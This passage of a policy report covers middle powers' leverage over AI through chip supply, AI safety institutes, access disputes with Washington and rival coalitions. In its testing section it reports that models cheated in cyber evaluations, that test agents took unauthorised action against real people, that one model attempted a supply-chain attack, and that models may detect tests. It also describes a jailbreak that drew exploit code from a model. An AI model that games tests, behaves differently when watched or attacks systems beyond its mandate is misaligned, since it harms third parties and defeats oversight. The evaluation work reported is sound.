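The threat quickly got Taiwan a meeting and did it almost no harm, because South Africa buys few chips and could not do much in return. But Taiwan's demand was also small, and South Africa agreed only to talk, not to restore the office's status. BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025) took the pause as a sign that Taiwan was uncomfortable with the tactic. In November the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, still listed chip curbs "among the options under assessment", according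 to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

The Dutch had a much worse experience with Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes cheap, simple chips for cars and electronics. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to take the power to block or reverse the company's decisions, citing poor governance and a risk that its technology would leave Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put an administrator in charge of almost all the shares. News reports called this a seizure, although the Chinese parent company, Wingtech, remained the owner.

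China banned exports of Nexperia's products on 4 October. Nexperia sends about 70% of the chips it makes in Europe to China for packaging, so the ban cut off much of its output. Carmakers warned of shutdowns within weeks, and Honda reduced production in North America. China began to allow exceptions after Trump and Xi met at the end of October. The minister suspended the order on 19 November, but the court's measures continued.

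Nexperia is an imperfect test of bargaining power because the Dutch were trying to protect technology, not extract a concession, but it does show how fast retaliation can arrive. The Dutch had authority over the headquarters but not over the next step in production, which was under China's authority. Other companies can make Nexperia's chips, which use old technology, but carmakers have to test a new part before they fit it, and they had only a few weeks of stock.

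### China's success with rare earths

China has shown that a chokepoint can change American policy. In autumn 2025 the US Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule extended trade restrictions on listed companies to any business at least half owned by them. China tightened its controls on rare earths, including through a rule covering foreign products that contained Chinese material, much like the American rule on foreign products. Within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend both measures until November 2026, according to ASML.

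None of the middle powers in the earlier cases won anything comparable from a great power. China had an input that American factories couldn't replace quickly, and an economy large enough to withstand any US response. Taiwan and the Netherlands have the first advantage but not the second.

### Chips for a safety commitment

No government is known to have traded chips or chip-making equipment for a commitment on AI safety. The nearest attempt was a rule the Biden administration published in January 2025, which would have tied large exports of AI chips to security conditions at the data centres that received them. The Trump administration dropped it in May, before companies had to comply. The rule was mainly meant to stop theft and resale to China, and it did not require any foreign government or company to promise to test its models for dangerous abilities.

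Governments that supply chips have asked for things other than safety. Taiwan wanted security and lower tariffs, and Forethought proposes that allies ask for access to frontier models. MIRI's proposed treaty links chips to safety, but it would use chip controls to enforce an agreement between governments, not to bargain for one.

Countries that supply chips or chipmaking equipment would find it hard to win safety commitments by threatening to cut off supplies. If the Dutch government forced American companies to accept outside testing, people in every country would be safer, but the Netherlands alone would face the retaliation. A laboratory's promise about training is also harder for outsiders to check than a tariff cut by Washington, which Taiwan could see at once, so the supplier would need inspectors too.

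Some safety concessions could still be small enough to win. An American company would give up little by sharing test results with an allied institute, and the results might be very useful to a government with no other way to examine the model. Stopping training would be a far greater sacrifice, and a government that believed it was in a race would probably accept years of slower chip supply to avoid it.

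### Whether to use the leverage

Forethought proposes that middle powers use their chips and equipment as a threat. Chatham House calls ASML a "geopolitical bargaining chip" for the Netherlands, but its proposal is milder. It suggests that governments with specialised suppliers make formal deals with AI companies, trading those suppliers' products for long-term access to models or compute.

Brookings agrees that the United States needs these suppliers but warns that their positions "should not be treated as instruments of pressure". Using them that way, it argues, would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. It expects Washington to react even to a cooperative project among them. The United States could attach conditions to exports of advanced processors, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, use security relationships to discourage countries from taking part, or impose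 tariffs on chips and chip-making equipment. Brookings would rather make the mutual dependence more visible and let it be "a reason for restraint on all sides".

The two positions are more similar than they seem, because restraint of this kind works only if Washington suspects that the suppliers might one day stop supplying, even though Brookings wants nobody to say so. Staying silent avoids an argument, but if a government never discusses its leverage, the other side may stop taking it seriously.

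In the worked example, a supplier that opens a dispute by demanding something new brings all the retaliation on itself, and at a cost of 90 a year it shouldn't make the threat. Suppose instead that Washington has already cut the supplier's access to AI models and raised tariffs. The supplier is then already bearing most of that 90, and will continue to whatever it does. If cutting off supply would add only another 20 a year, the totals return to 400 against 200 and the threat becomes believable again. This suggests that chips are more useful for deterring the United States from withdrawing something than for making it promise something new, as a safety commitment usually would be.

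Even the defensive use has limits. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the American military, so Washington could always punish them further, and Taiwan can't risk losing that protection. The Netherlands is less exposed, but ASML can't make its machines without American parts.

### What would settle the matter

Better estimates of replacement times would help most in judging how much bargaining power chips give. Governments could ask chipmakers, in confidence, how long they would need to qualify a second source for each machine and material, and then publish the totals. Current estimates range from a year for hydrogen fluoride to a decade or more for EUV machines, with little reliable evidence in between. If TSMC's factories in Arizona can make and package the newest AI chips within about two years of its factories in Taiwan doing so, the most Taiwan could gain by cutting off supply will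 be much smaller than its market share implies.

The records of the 2023 talks between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan would show whether the Dutch and Japanese asked for anything in return for controlling exports of their chipmaking tools, and whether American officials took the request seriously. If they asked for a lot and got it, these suppliers have more bargaining power than the public cases suggest.

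The direct test would be a middle power withholding something that a great power can't replace for several years. Japan could have done this to South Korea, a much weaker target, but did not. A more likely test is another American order that cuts foreign users off from a frontier model. If supplier countries responded by delaying export licences for machines or materials, and Washington then restored access, Forethought's case would be much stronger. If Washington instead raised tariffs or held back arms and the suppliers gave way, Brookings would have been right to advise against withholding supplies.

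ASML, TSMC or their governments could offer an AI developer priority access to scarce capacity in return for independent safety testing before release. A single contract of this kind would show how much an AI company would do for favorable treatment from a supplier. Because the offer threatens nobody, it could be tried without setting off a trade war.

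## What technical expertise buys

A state can gain influence over AI without making chips or models if it is good at finding out what models can do. Companies want to hear about flaws before criminals find them, and governments want a second opinion on what the companies tell them. When Britain set up its AI safety institute in 2023, its government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers had no common standard for testing their own models, and that only governments could run national security tests, which require very sensitive knowledge. A government already employs people who know the secrets needed to judge whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon, while few people at an AI company are allowed to read them.

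### From access agreement to finding

No British law requires developers to hand over models for testing before release, so the AI Security Institute relies on voluntary arrangements with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Developers agreed at the Bletchley summit in 2023 to give early access, but a committee of MPs found in 2024 that the institute still couldn't get some of their models, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*.

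The company then decides how much access to give testers. With the simplest access, they send prompts and read the answers, much as a customer would. Experts quoted in RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* consider this increasingly inadequate, because a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently. They suggest that testers may need to read the model's raw reasoning and examine its internal workings. More access also exposes trade secrets and gives thieves another way in. For tests that the AI Security Institute described in September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI supplied unpublished tools and details of their safeguards.

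The AI Security Institute runs several kinds of tests. To measure hacking ability, it puts an AI agent in a simulated computer network and records how much of a multi-step attack the agent completes. To measure safeguards, its staff try to write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Scores depend on how hard the testers try. The institute found that raising the limit on the computing power an agent may use changes its measured ability. It also found that models cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations.

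Testing can itself cause harm. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, the institute's AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which is tampering with software that other people will install. It has since tightened the security of its test environment and says that work remains. A government could reasonably ask about this incident before letting foreigners test its companies' strongest models.

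The institute sends what it finds to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. By May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). OpenAI has said British testers sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

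The institute publishes some results, such as its finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to end. Other results stay private. In January 2026 the government told Parliament that it does not give a running commentary on which models it is testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The institute doesn't pass or fail models and can't stop a release. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs that they would halt or withdraw a model if the institute or the security services showed them convincing evidence of danger. OpenAI's representative added that the company doesn't always control models that other companies host, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. A company could also change a model after the test. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* warned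 in 2024 of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version and billions of people use another.

### Five institutes compared

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in an October 2026 speech that it had more than a hundred technical staff. The Star reports that the institute has £360 million in funding, which must cover several years, and that its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has about $10 million.

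Britain's institute is also far larger than those of the other middle powers.

| Institute | Host | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Central government | £66 million a year | Over 100 technical experts, October 2026 |
| Japan, 2024 | State information-technology agency | Part of its host's budget | About 30 in late 2025, with plans to double |
| South Korea, 2024 | State electronics research institute | Part of its host's budget | About 30 planned at launch |
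| Singapore, 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million for the centre that became the institute | Mostly university researchers |
| Canada, 2024 | Federal ministry | C$50 million over five years | Small office that funds outside researchers |

The annual budget of Canada's institute is roughly a twelfth of Britain's. Unlike Britain's, South Korea's institute has a basis in law, because the country's AI Basic Act provides for it.

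The institutes differ more in their access to models than in their funding. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that Britain's institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Japan's institute signed a cooperation memorandum with Anthropic in October 2025. The Canadian, South Korean and Singaporean institutes have mostly published work on models already on the market. Membership of an international network matters more to them.

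### The network and its joint tests

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network began work that November in San Francisco, at the meeting Audrey Tang attended from Taiwan. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but weren't founders, while Kenya was a founder but hadn't signed.

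In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. Dropping the word "safety" suited the American government, which had already taken it out of its own institute's name. The members met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue working on common methods.

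Its joint exercises have tested the testers as much as the models:

| Exercise | What members tested | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, invented facts and several languages | Small differences in set-up could change the scores |
| Published June 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, on five kinds of harm in ten languages | Safeguards were somewhat weaker outside English, especially against jailbreaks, and automated graders needed human checks |
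| Published July 2025 | AI agents, on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Mainly lessons about method, since an agent's settings and tools affect the result |

In the language exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts. The result supports Balaraman Ravindran's argument for India that a model can pass in English and fail in other languages. Kenya and Singapore were more than junior partners in the exercise, because the UK has no special advantage in judging answers in Swahili or Malay.

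None of the three exercises gave the smaller members access to an unreleased frontier model. Such access has come through bilateral work, mostly between Britain and the United States, whose AI safety institutes jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in 2024. In July 2026 the two bodies assessed China's Kimi K3 together and found that it trailed leading American closed models in cyber ability. Britain has also agreed to work with Australia's institute and with Germany.

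### Who is outside

Singapore was the only founding member from Southeast Asia, Kenya was the only one from Africa, and there were none from Latin America. India was not a founding member, and its institute had still not opened in October 2026. The 2025 exercise covered ten languages, but not Spanish or Portuguese, so the members learned nothing about how well the safeguards worked for most Latin Americans.

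Governments left out of the network struggle to catch up, because they need testers to be useful to it and would gain experience fastest by working inside it. In October 2025 the leaders of ASEAN, Southeast Asia's main political grouping, endorsed a plan for an alternative, an AI safety network of their own.

Open tools also help outsiders evaluate models. Britain's institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so a ministry in Lima can test any model it can download or rent. Inspect doesn't help with models that a company shares only with selected users. Even the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

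### The blocked British access

Britain was warned in June 2026 that it could lose access to American AI models, when Washington barred foreigners from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Britain asked for an exemption and was refused, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. When the order ended, Fable 5 became widely available, but Mythos 5 returned only to federally approved American organisations, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*. An executive order had meanwhile set out a voluntary scheme for the US government to preview new models before other trusted partners (RUSI, *Gatekeeping the Frontier*). In August the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating models, so allies couldn't see how they fitted into it (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI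 framework under wraps*, 2026).

Britain lost access on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. It was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. The best first-hand evidence is a letter from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The passages ITPro quotes don't mention any White House role.

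Politico reported in late September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An unnamed senior American official said the reason was that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official said that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

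His account is hard to reconcile with the institute's record. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and had seen Mythos and Fable in June. The policy may have been newer than he implied, or Washington may have finished its own review of those models first. Nobody has published the request or its date. As far as anyone has disclosed, it had no legal force, but companies that depend on Washington's goodwill had good reason to comply.

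The known loss is the pre-release test of Mythos 5.1. This was serious because Anthropic did not sell that model to the public, so the institute couldn't buy access afterwards. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Press reports said the institute would miss pre-release tests of those models too, but neither company confirmed it. The institute kept working on models it already had, and on 28 September it published a finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

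The block ended after about six weeks. On 12 October Narayan said that Britain had been talking to the US government and the laboratories to keep its access. He mentioned the UN General Assembly and a meeting of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, citing The Telegraph, attributes the White House's change of mind to his lobbying. Neither government has published terms, so it isn't clear whether Britain offered anything in return or whether American officials had finished their review.

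It is also unclear how much access Britain got back. The only model Narayan named was Gemini 4 Argon, from Google, which was not among the companies the White House had reportedly asked to hold back. He said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest generation, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

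### Convening scientists

Expertise can also help a country bring rivals together, even without access to unreleased models. In April 2025 Singapore hosted more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from leading American companies and Chinese universities. They produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which divides the research into assessing a system's risks, building systems that are trustworthy from the start, and monitoring and controlling systems in use. The Consensus points out that competitors can share some of this research without helping one another's products, much as rival airlines share information on accidents.

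Governments agreed at Bletchley to commission the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence. Yoshua Bengio chairs it and the British institute coordinates it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. About 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers to the first edition. The report describes risks and the evidence for them without recommending policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to take part. The United States still declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*.

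Britain and Singapore have gained influence over which questions researchers and officials discuss, for a tiny fraction of what a training run costs. Britain is now trying to influence company practice too. On the day of Narayan's speech, its institute published a non-binding list of the technical precautions it thinks developers most urgently need.

### Neutral verifiers

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, neither would trust the other to comply, and each would fear that the other's inspectors were spies. Some researchers therefore suggest that middle powers do the checking. Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. In 1976 Sweden persuaded the disarmament conference in Geneva to create a Group of Scientific Experts, which Swedish scientists chaired for two decades. The group designed a worldwide network of seismic stations to detect underground nuclear tests and rehearsed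 it in three trials. Governments then built on the design for the monitoring system in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Sweden did this without nuclear weapons of its own, drawing on its seismologists and an early start.

Sweden's seismologists had an easier task than anyone verifying AI training would, because an underground nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries and nobody needs permission to measure it. A training run produces no comparable signal. Satellites can spot a large data centre and its power supply but can't show what the chips are doing, so a verifier would need access to the data centre itself.

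A small state with inspection access might not need to see everything. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips record occasional snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would also record how it trained the model, and inspectors would re-run a random sample of training segments to check that this record reproduces the snapshots. Suppose a developer hides forbidden work in 1% of the segments and inspectors re-run 300 of them. The chance of missing every bad segment is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so inspectors would detect the cheating about 95% of the time. The sample size needed depends on the share of bad segments and hardly at all on the length of the run, so a small state could check a very large project.

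Random checks work only on runs that a developer declares. To find hidden ones, inspectors would also need the chip tracking and site visits that MIRI's treaty proposes. Above all, both governments would have to let them in. The inspectors would need computers that both sides trust and a way to re-run training without taking the model or its data. If the agreement limited abilities instead of computing, they would also need to test what a model can do.

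Britain is the best equipped for this, and Andy Burnham has offered to be an "honest broker", but the country is poorly placed to be neutral. It is a close American ally, its institute assessed a Chinese model jointly with an American agency, and a request from the White House was enough to interrupt the institute's access to American models. China would have little reason to trust an inspector that the other party can shut out. Singapore has better relations with both powers and has hosted scientists from both, but its institute is much smaller and it has joined Washington's supply-chain declarations. A group of countries that shared staff, money and equipment might look more neutral than any one of them, and would be harder to pressure.

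### Whether Washington can take it away

When Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, called it "just the start of what is to come". He wrote that any British AI strategy that relied on the AI Security Institute for more than two years "is unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so it will see a foreign body's early access to the best models as a leak.

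Britain's defenders reply that a good evaluator becomes hard to replace. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, governments, companies and researchers depend on the institute's evaluations of more than 30 frontier models. The institute has a far larger budget than its American counterpart. It also sees unreleased models from several competing companies, which don't show them to one another, so it can notice when the models share a weakness.

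The reply holds up better for the companies than for the American government. OpenAI and Anthropic get free help from people with security clearances, and both have publicly praised the arrangement. But the government is building its own capacity. CAISI signed further agreements in May 2026 to test models before release (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)), and private firms also do this work. Britain publishes its tools, which makes it influential but also easier to do without, since an American official can use Inspect without asking anyone in London. There is no public evidence that the United States suffered during the six weeks when it held models back.

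If the institute lost early access, it could still test open-weight models without anyone's permission. In July 2026 it found that the best of these matched the cyber ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. But it would learn about new dangers late, when attackers might already be using them.

MPs want access to AI models to depend on law rather than goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee recommended a separate regulator that could require independent checks and delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Such a law would help with a reluctant company that sells in Britain.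 It would do much less about a model that Washington reserves for American organisations, because the developer could choose not to offer it in Britain. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access instead of relying on commercial contracts. That would rightly involve Washington, but Britain would need something to offer, as the June refusal shows that friendship alone wasn't enough.

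The companies' safety reports will show whether the October settlement is real. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on independent external testing, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish similar documents. If the reports on the companies' most restricted models regularly list pre-release tests by the British institute, including during a future quarrel between London and Washington, McBride will have been too pessimistic. Another unexplained closed period would support his view, as would a shift to giving Britain models only after they go on sale.

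If a company delayed a launch or changed its training because of a British finding, and said so, that would be stronger evidence of influence than any number of access agreements. A Chinese developer allowing a foreign institute to examine a model before release would be the equivalent evidence for neutral verification. The work on Kimi K3 doesn't provide that evidence, because anyone could download the model.

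## Whether a coalition can withstand American and Chinese pressure

When the White House held up Britain's access to new American models in September 2026, Britain lobbied alone to regain it. Several countries objecting together would be harder to refuse if none of them settled separately. But both great powers give them reasons to settle. The United States can offer investment, chips and the best models, and some of its officials want partners to choose a side. China offers membership of a new organisation, and its companies release strong models that anyone can download.

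### What Pax Silica offers and asks

The State Department launched Pax Silica to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure a country. At the launch, it said it didn't want to isolate anyone, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Members are supposed to run joint projects, coordinate export controls and gradually rely less on rival countries for minerals, chips and AI models, according to InfoCom.

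Seven countries signed Pax Silica at its launch in December 2025, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Ten more signed in one week of June 2026, around the second summit, bringing the total to 24, and it reached 25 by August.

The founding declaration isn't binding, and the projects so far are modest. Jacob Helberg, who runs the initiative, listed some of them in IANS's *AI security* (2026): $50 million in aid for an AI logistics platform in Panama, a manufacturing curriculum written with Stanford University, and an economic security zone in the Philippines. The Philippine government expects to sign before the end of 2026. The zone's first hub would cover 1,620 hectares in Tarlac province. The climate activist Greta Thunberg joined opponents of the project in November, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026).

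Washington also wants its partners to regulate lightly. In June, 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement, which commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The mandatory testing in the Call for Control is a strict rule by most definitions. A government could sign both because neither is binding, but any AI law it then wrote would break one of the two commitments.

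### France's objections

On 27 March, EU governments failed to authorise the European Commission to negotiate entry to Pax Silica. Most supported the idea, but France would have voted against it, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* reports that France saw the initiative as an attempt to colonise Europe and a contradiction of the EU's own plans for technological sovereignty. French diplomats denied that France had stood alone, saying that seven other members had also asked for clarification and challenged the American approach to the negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *Pax Silica and semi-conductors* (2026).

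The Commission won the governments over by early June with guarantees about how the initiative would work and what role member states would have, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. It announced on 25 June that it had signed for the EU. The objectors had delayed entry by about three months and gained more say over what the Commission does in their name. But the Commission gave these guarantees to its own member states, and the EU signed the same declaration as everyone else.

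Greece, Finland and Sweden had already signed individually, so France couldn't have kept Europe out. Coalitions that negotiate as one often have this problem. Any member that wants the deal more than the others can sign first, which leaves those still holding out with less to bargain with.

### The San Francisco Declaration

Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates joined the United States in signing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. Under the declaration, the signatories will jointly protect sensitive technologies, including software, materials and knowledge, whose theft or transfer would give "hostile actors" a military advantage or undue economic leverage. They will also jointly protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, power and communications networks. The text doesn't mention China.

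The State Department proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy; AI use in important sectors; supply chains; "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs; and the security and resilience of AI. Officials at the meeting discussed what the groups could deliver in six months (WAM, *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco*, 2026). The American version of the text calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's official term since September. According to a footnote, some signatories call it artificial intelligence (Tseng, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, 2026).

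The signatories also support coordinated efforts against "economic coercion". They plainly have China's mineral restrictions in mind, but the phrase could also apply to other cases. Britain signed about a month after regaining access to the American models that the White House had asked companies to withhold, and the declaration includes no procedure for Britain to complain if that happens again.

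### China's organisation and its open models

China's offer looks less demanding. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The article mentions no duty to buy Chinese technology or to stay out of other groups.

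China can be relaxed about American partners joining WAICO, because each one that joins makes China's opposition to "exclusive groupings" look more reasonable. Its foreign ministry raised that objection in response to the San Francisco Declaration. The United States has more to offer, so it can ask for more.

China's open-weight models probably matter more than WAICO. Xi Jinping promoted them as an alternative to American technology when he launched the organisation, and they have quickly gained ground on OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, according to Business Today's *Can’t have both*. They are cheap, and nobody can withdraw a copy that a ministry already has, which appeals to a country that has just lost access to an American model.

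A government doesn't have to join anything to use Chinese open-weight models. India belongs to the American-led Pax Silica and still lets Indian companies host them. China also has less control over the models' users than it would over customers of a paid service.

### Kazakhstan in both camps

Kazakhstan tested how far a country can cooperate with both the United States and China. On 25 June 2026 it became the first Central Asian state to join Pax Silica, and its government said membership could bring investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure. Three weeks later it became a founding member of WAICO.

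In August, Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) described a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. According to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, the draft says countries can't combine membership of Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft also tells partners that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". An American official told Reuters that countries "can't have it both ways".

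The draft was undated, and the official couldn't tell Reuters when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. The State Department declined to comment. The draft is therefore better evidence of what some officials want than of American policy. Pax Silica had 25 signatories in both August and early November, which suggests that Washington hadn't expelled any of them.

Washington needs critical minerals, and Kazakhstan is potentially a major source of them. Expelling it would push those minerals towards China. Washington might be less patient with a country that lacks such an asset. Reuters calls Kazakhstan the only state known to have joined both groups, but *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (Kemelova, 2026) also names Qatar as a WAICO founder. If that is right, the United States invited a member of China's organisation to sign the San Francisco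 Declaration three months after the draft leaked, and the threat is less credible than it sounds.

The draft doesn't name China, and its wording could cover any initiative Washington dislikes, including a coalition of middle powers that sets its own limits on AI. Washington hasn't read it that way so far, since three backers of the Call for Control were among the San Francisco signatories.

### The June order

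The clearest case of American pressure came in June 2026, when Washington targeted a company. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while only a few trusted partners received Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of those safeguards. They got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive on 12 June, citing national security. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave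 no details of the security concern.

Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reason for it. It tested weaker models, including its own cheaper ones and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. If it is correct, the order cut off Canadian banks and Japanese ministries from the model while attackers could still get the same capabilities elsewhere.

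Washington let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises designated US government partners earlier access to its most advanced models, quick warnings about serious flaws, and computing power for their research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited commitments by the company as the reason for lifting the controls, according to DW.

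Foreign governments regained access to the product but received no new rights. The US government and Anthropic had settled the matter between themselves, although most of the affected countries had no part in the original dispute.

### How the allies reacted

The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, three days after the order. Several concluded that they needed alternatives. Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that "we will have done something wrong if we just accept this" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The EU said the decision underlined its need for "technological sovereignty" (Semafor, *White House Anthropic block set to dominate G7*).

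France acted fastest. Its prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the civil service would use a tool built on Mistral's models and that a French company would replace the American firm Palantir at the domestic intelligence agency. Palantir replied that its contract was still fully in effect. *Trump’s Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* (Bergen and Nussbaum) reported that Mistral and Canada's Cohere stood to gain customers. Cohere said it had received a "huge" number of enquiries.

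The same leaders also asked for an exemption. They discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the strongest American models (Reuters, *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Sources argued that allies could then strengthen their cyber defences against China. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government" (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). Emmanuel Macron expected progress within weeks and wanted a "smooth government-to-government relationship" on security (Newsday, 2026). In their much milder joint statement, the leaders pledged closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cyber experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (iTnews, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*).

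A trusted-partner list is a poor basis for a coalition because each government has a reason to get onto it and, once there, little reason to complain on behalf of those left off. The list also didn't protect Britain, a G7 member, which lost early access in September.

No reported reaction from Évian included a threat to withhold chip machines, materials or anything else the United States needs. The Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration while the order was still in force. But the crisis lasted 18 days, and governments that expected it to end soon had good reason not to start a trade war. A six-month ban would have been a better test of whether they could act together.

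### American chips in other countries' data centres

On the day of the San Francisco Declaration, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Export controls had kept the best chips out of China, but Chinese developers could still rent time on them abroad. Since 19 November, advanced chips have needed an American licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

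A data centre operator in a third country must now know who its large customers are and who owns them. If it serves Chinese companies on a large scale, it must either apply for a licence or give up those customers. The host government has no formal part in that decision, even if it subsidised the data centre and supplies the electricity. The rule applies to the chip wherever it is, much as the foreign direct product rule applies to Dutch machines that use American technology.

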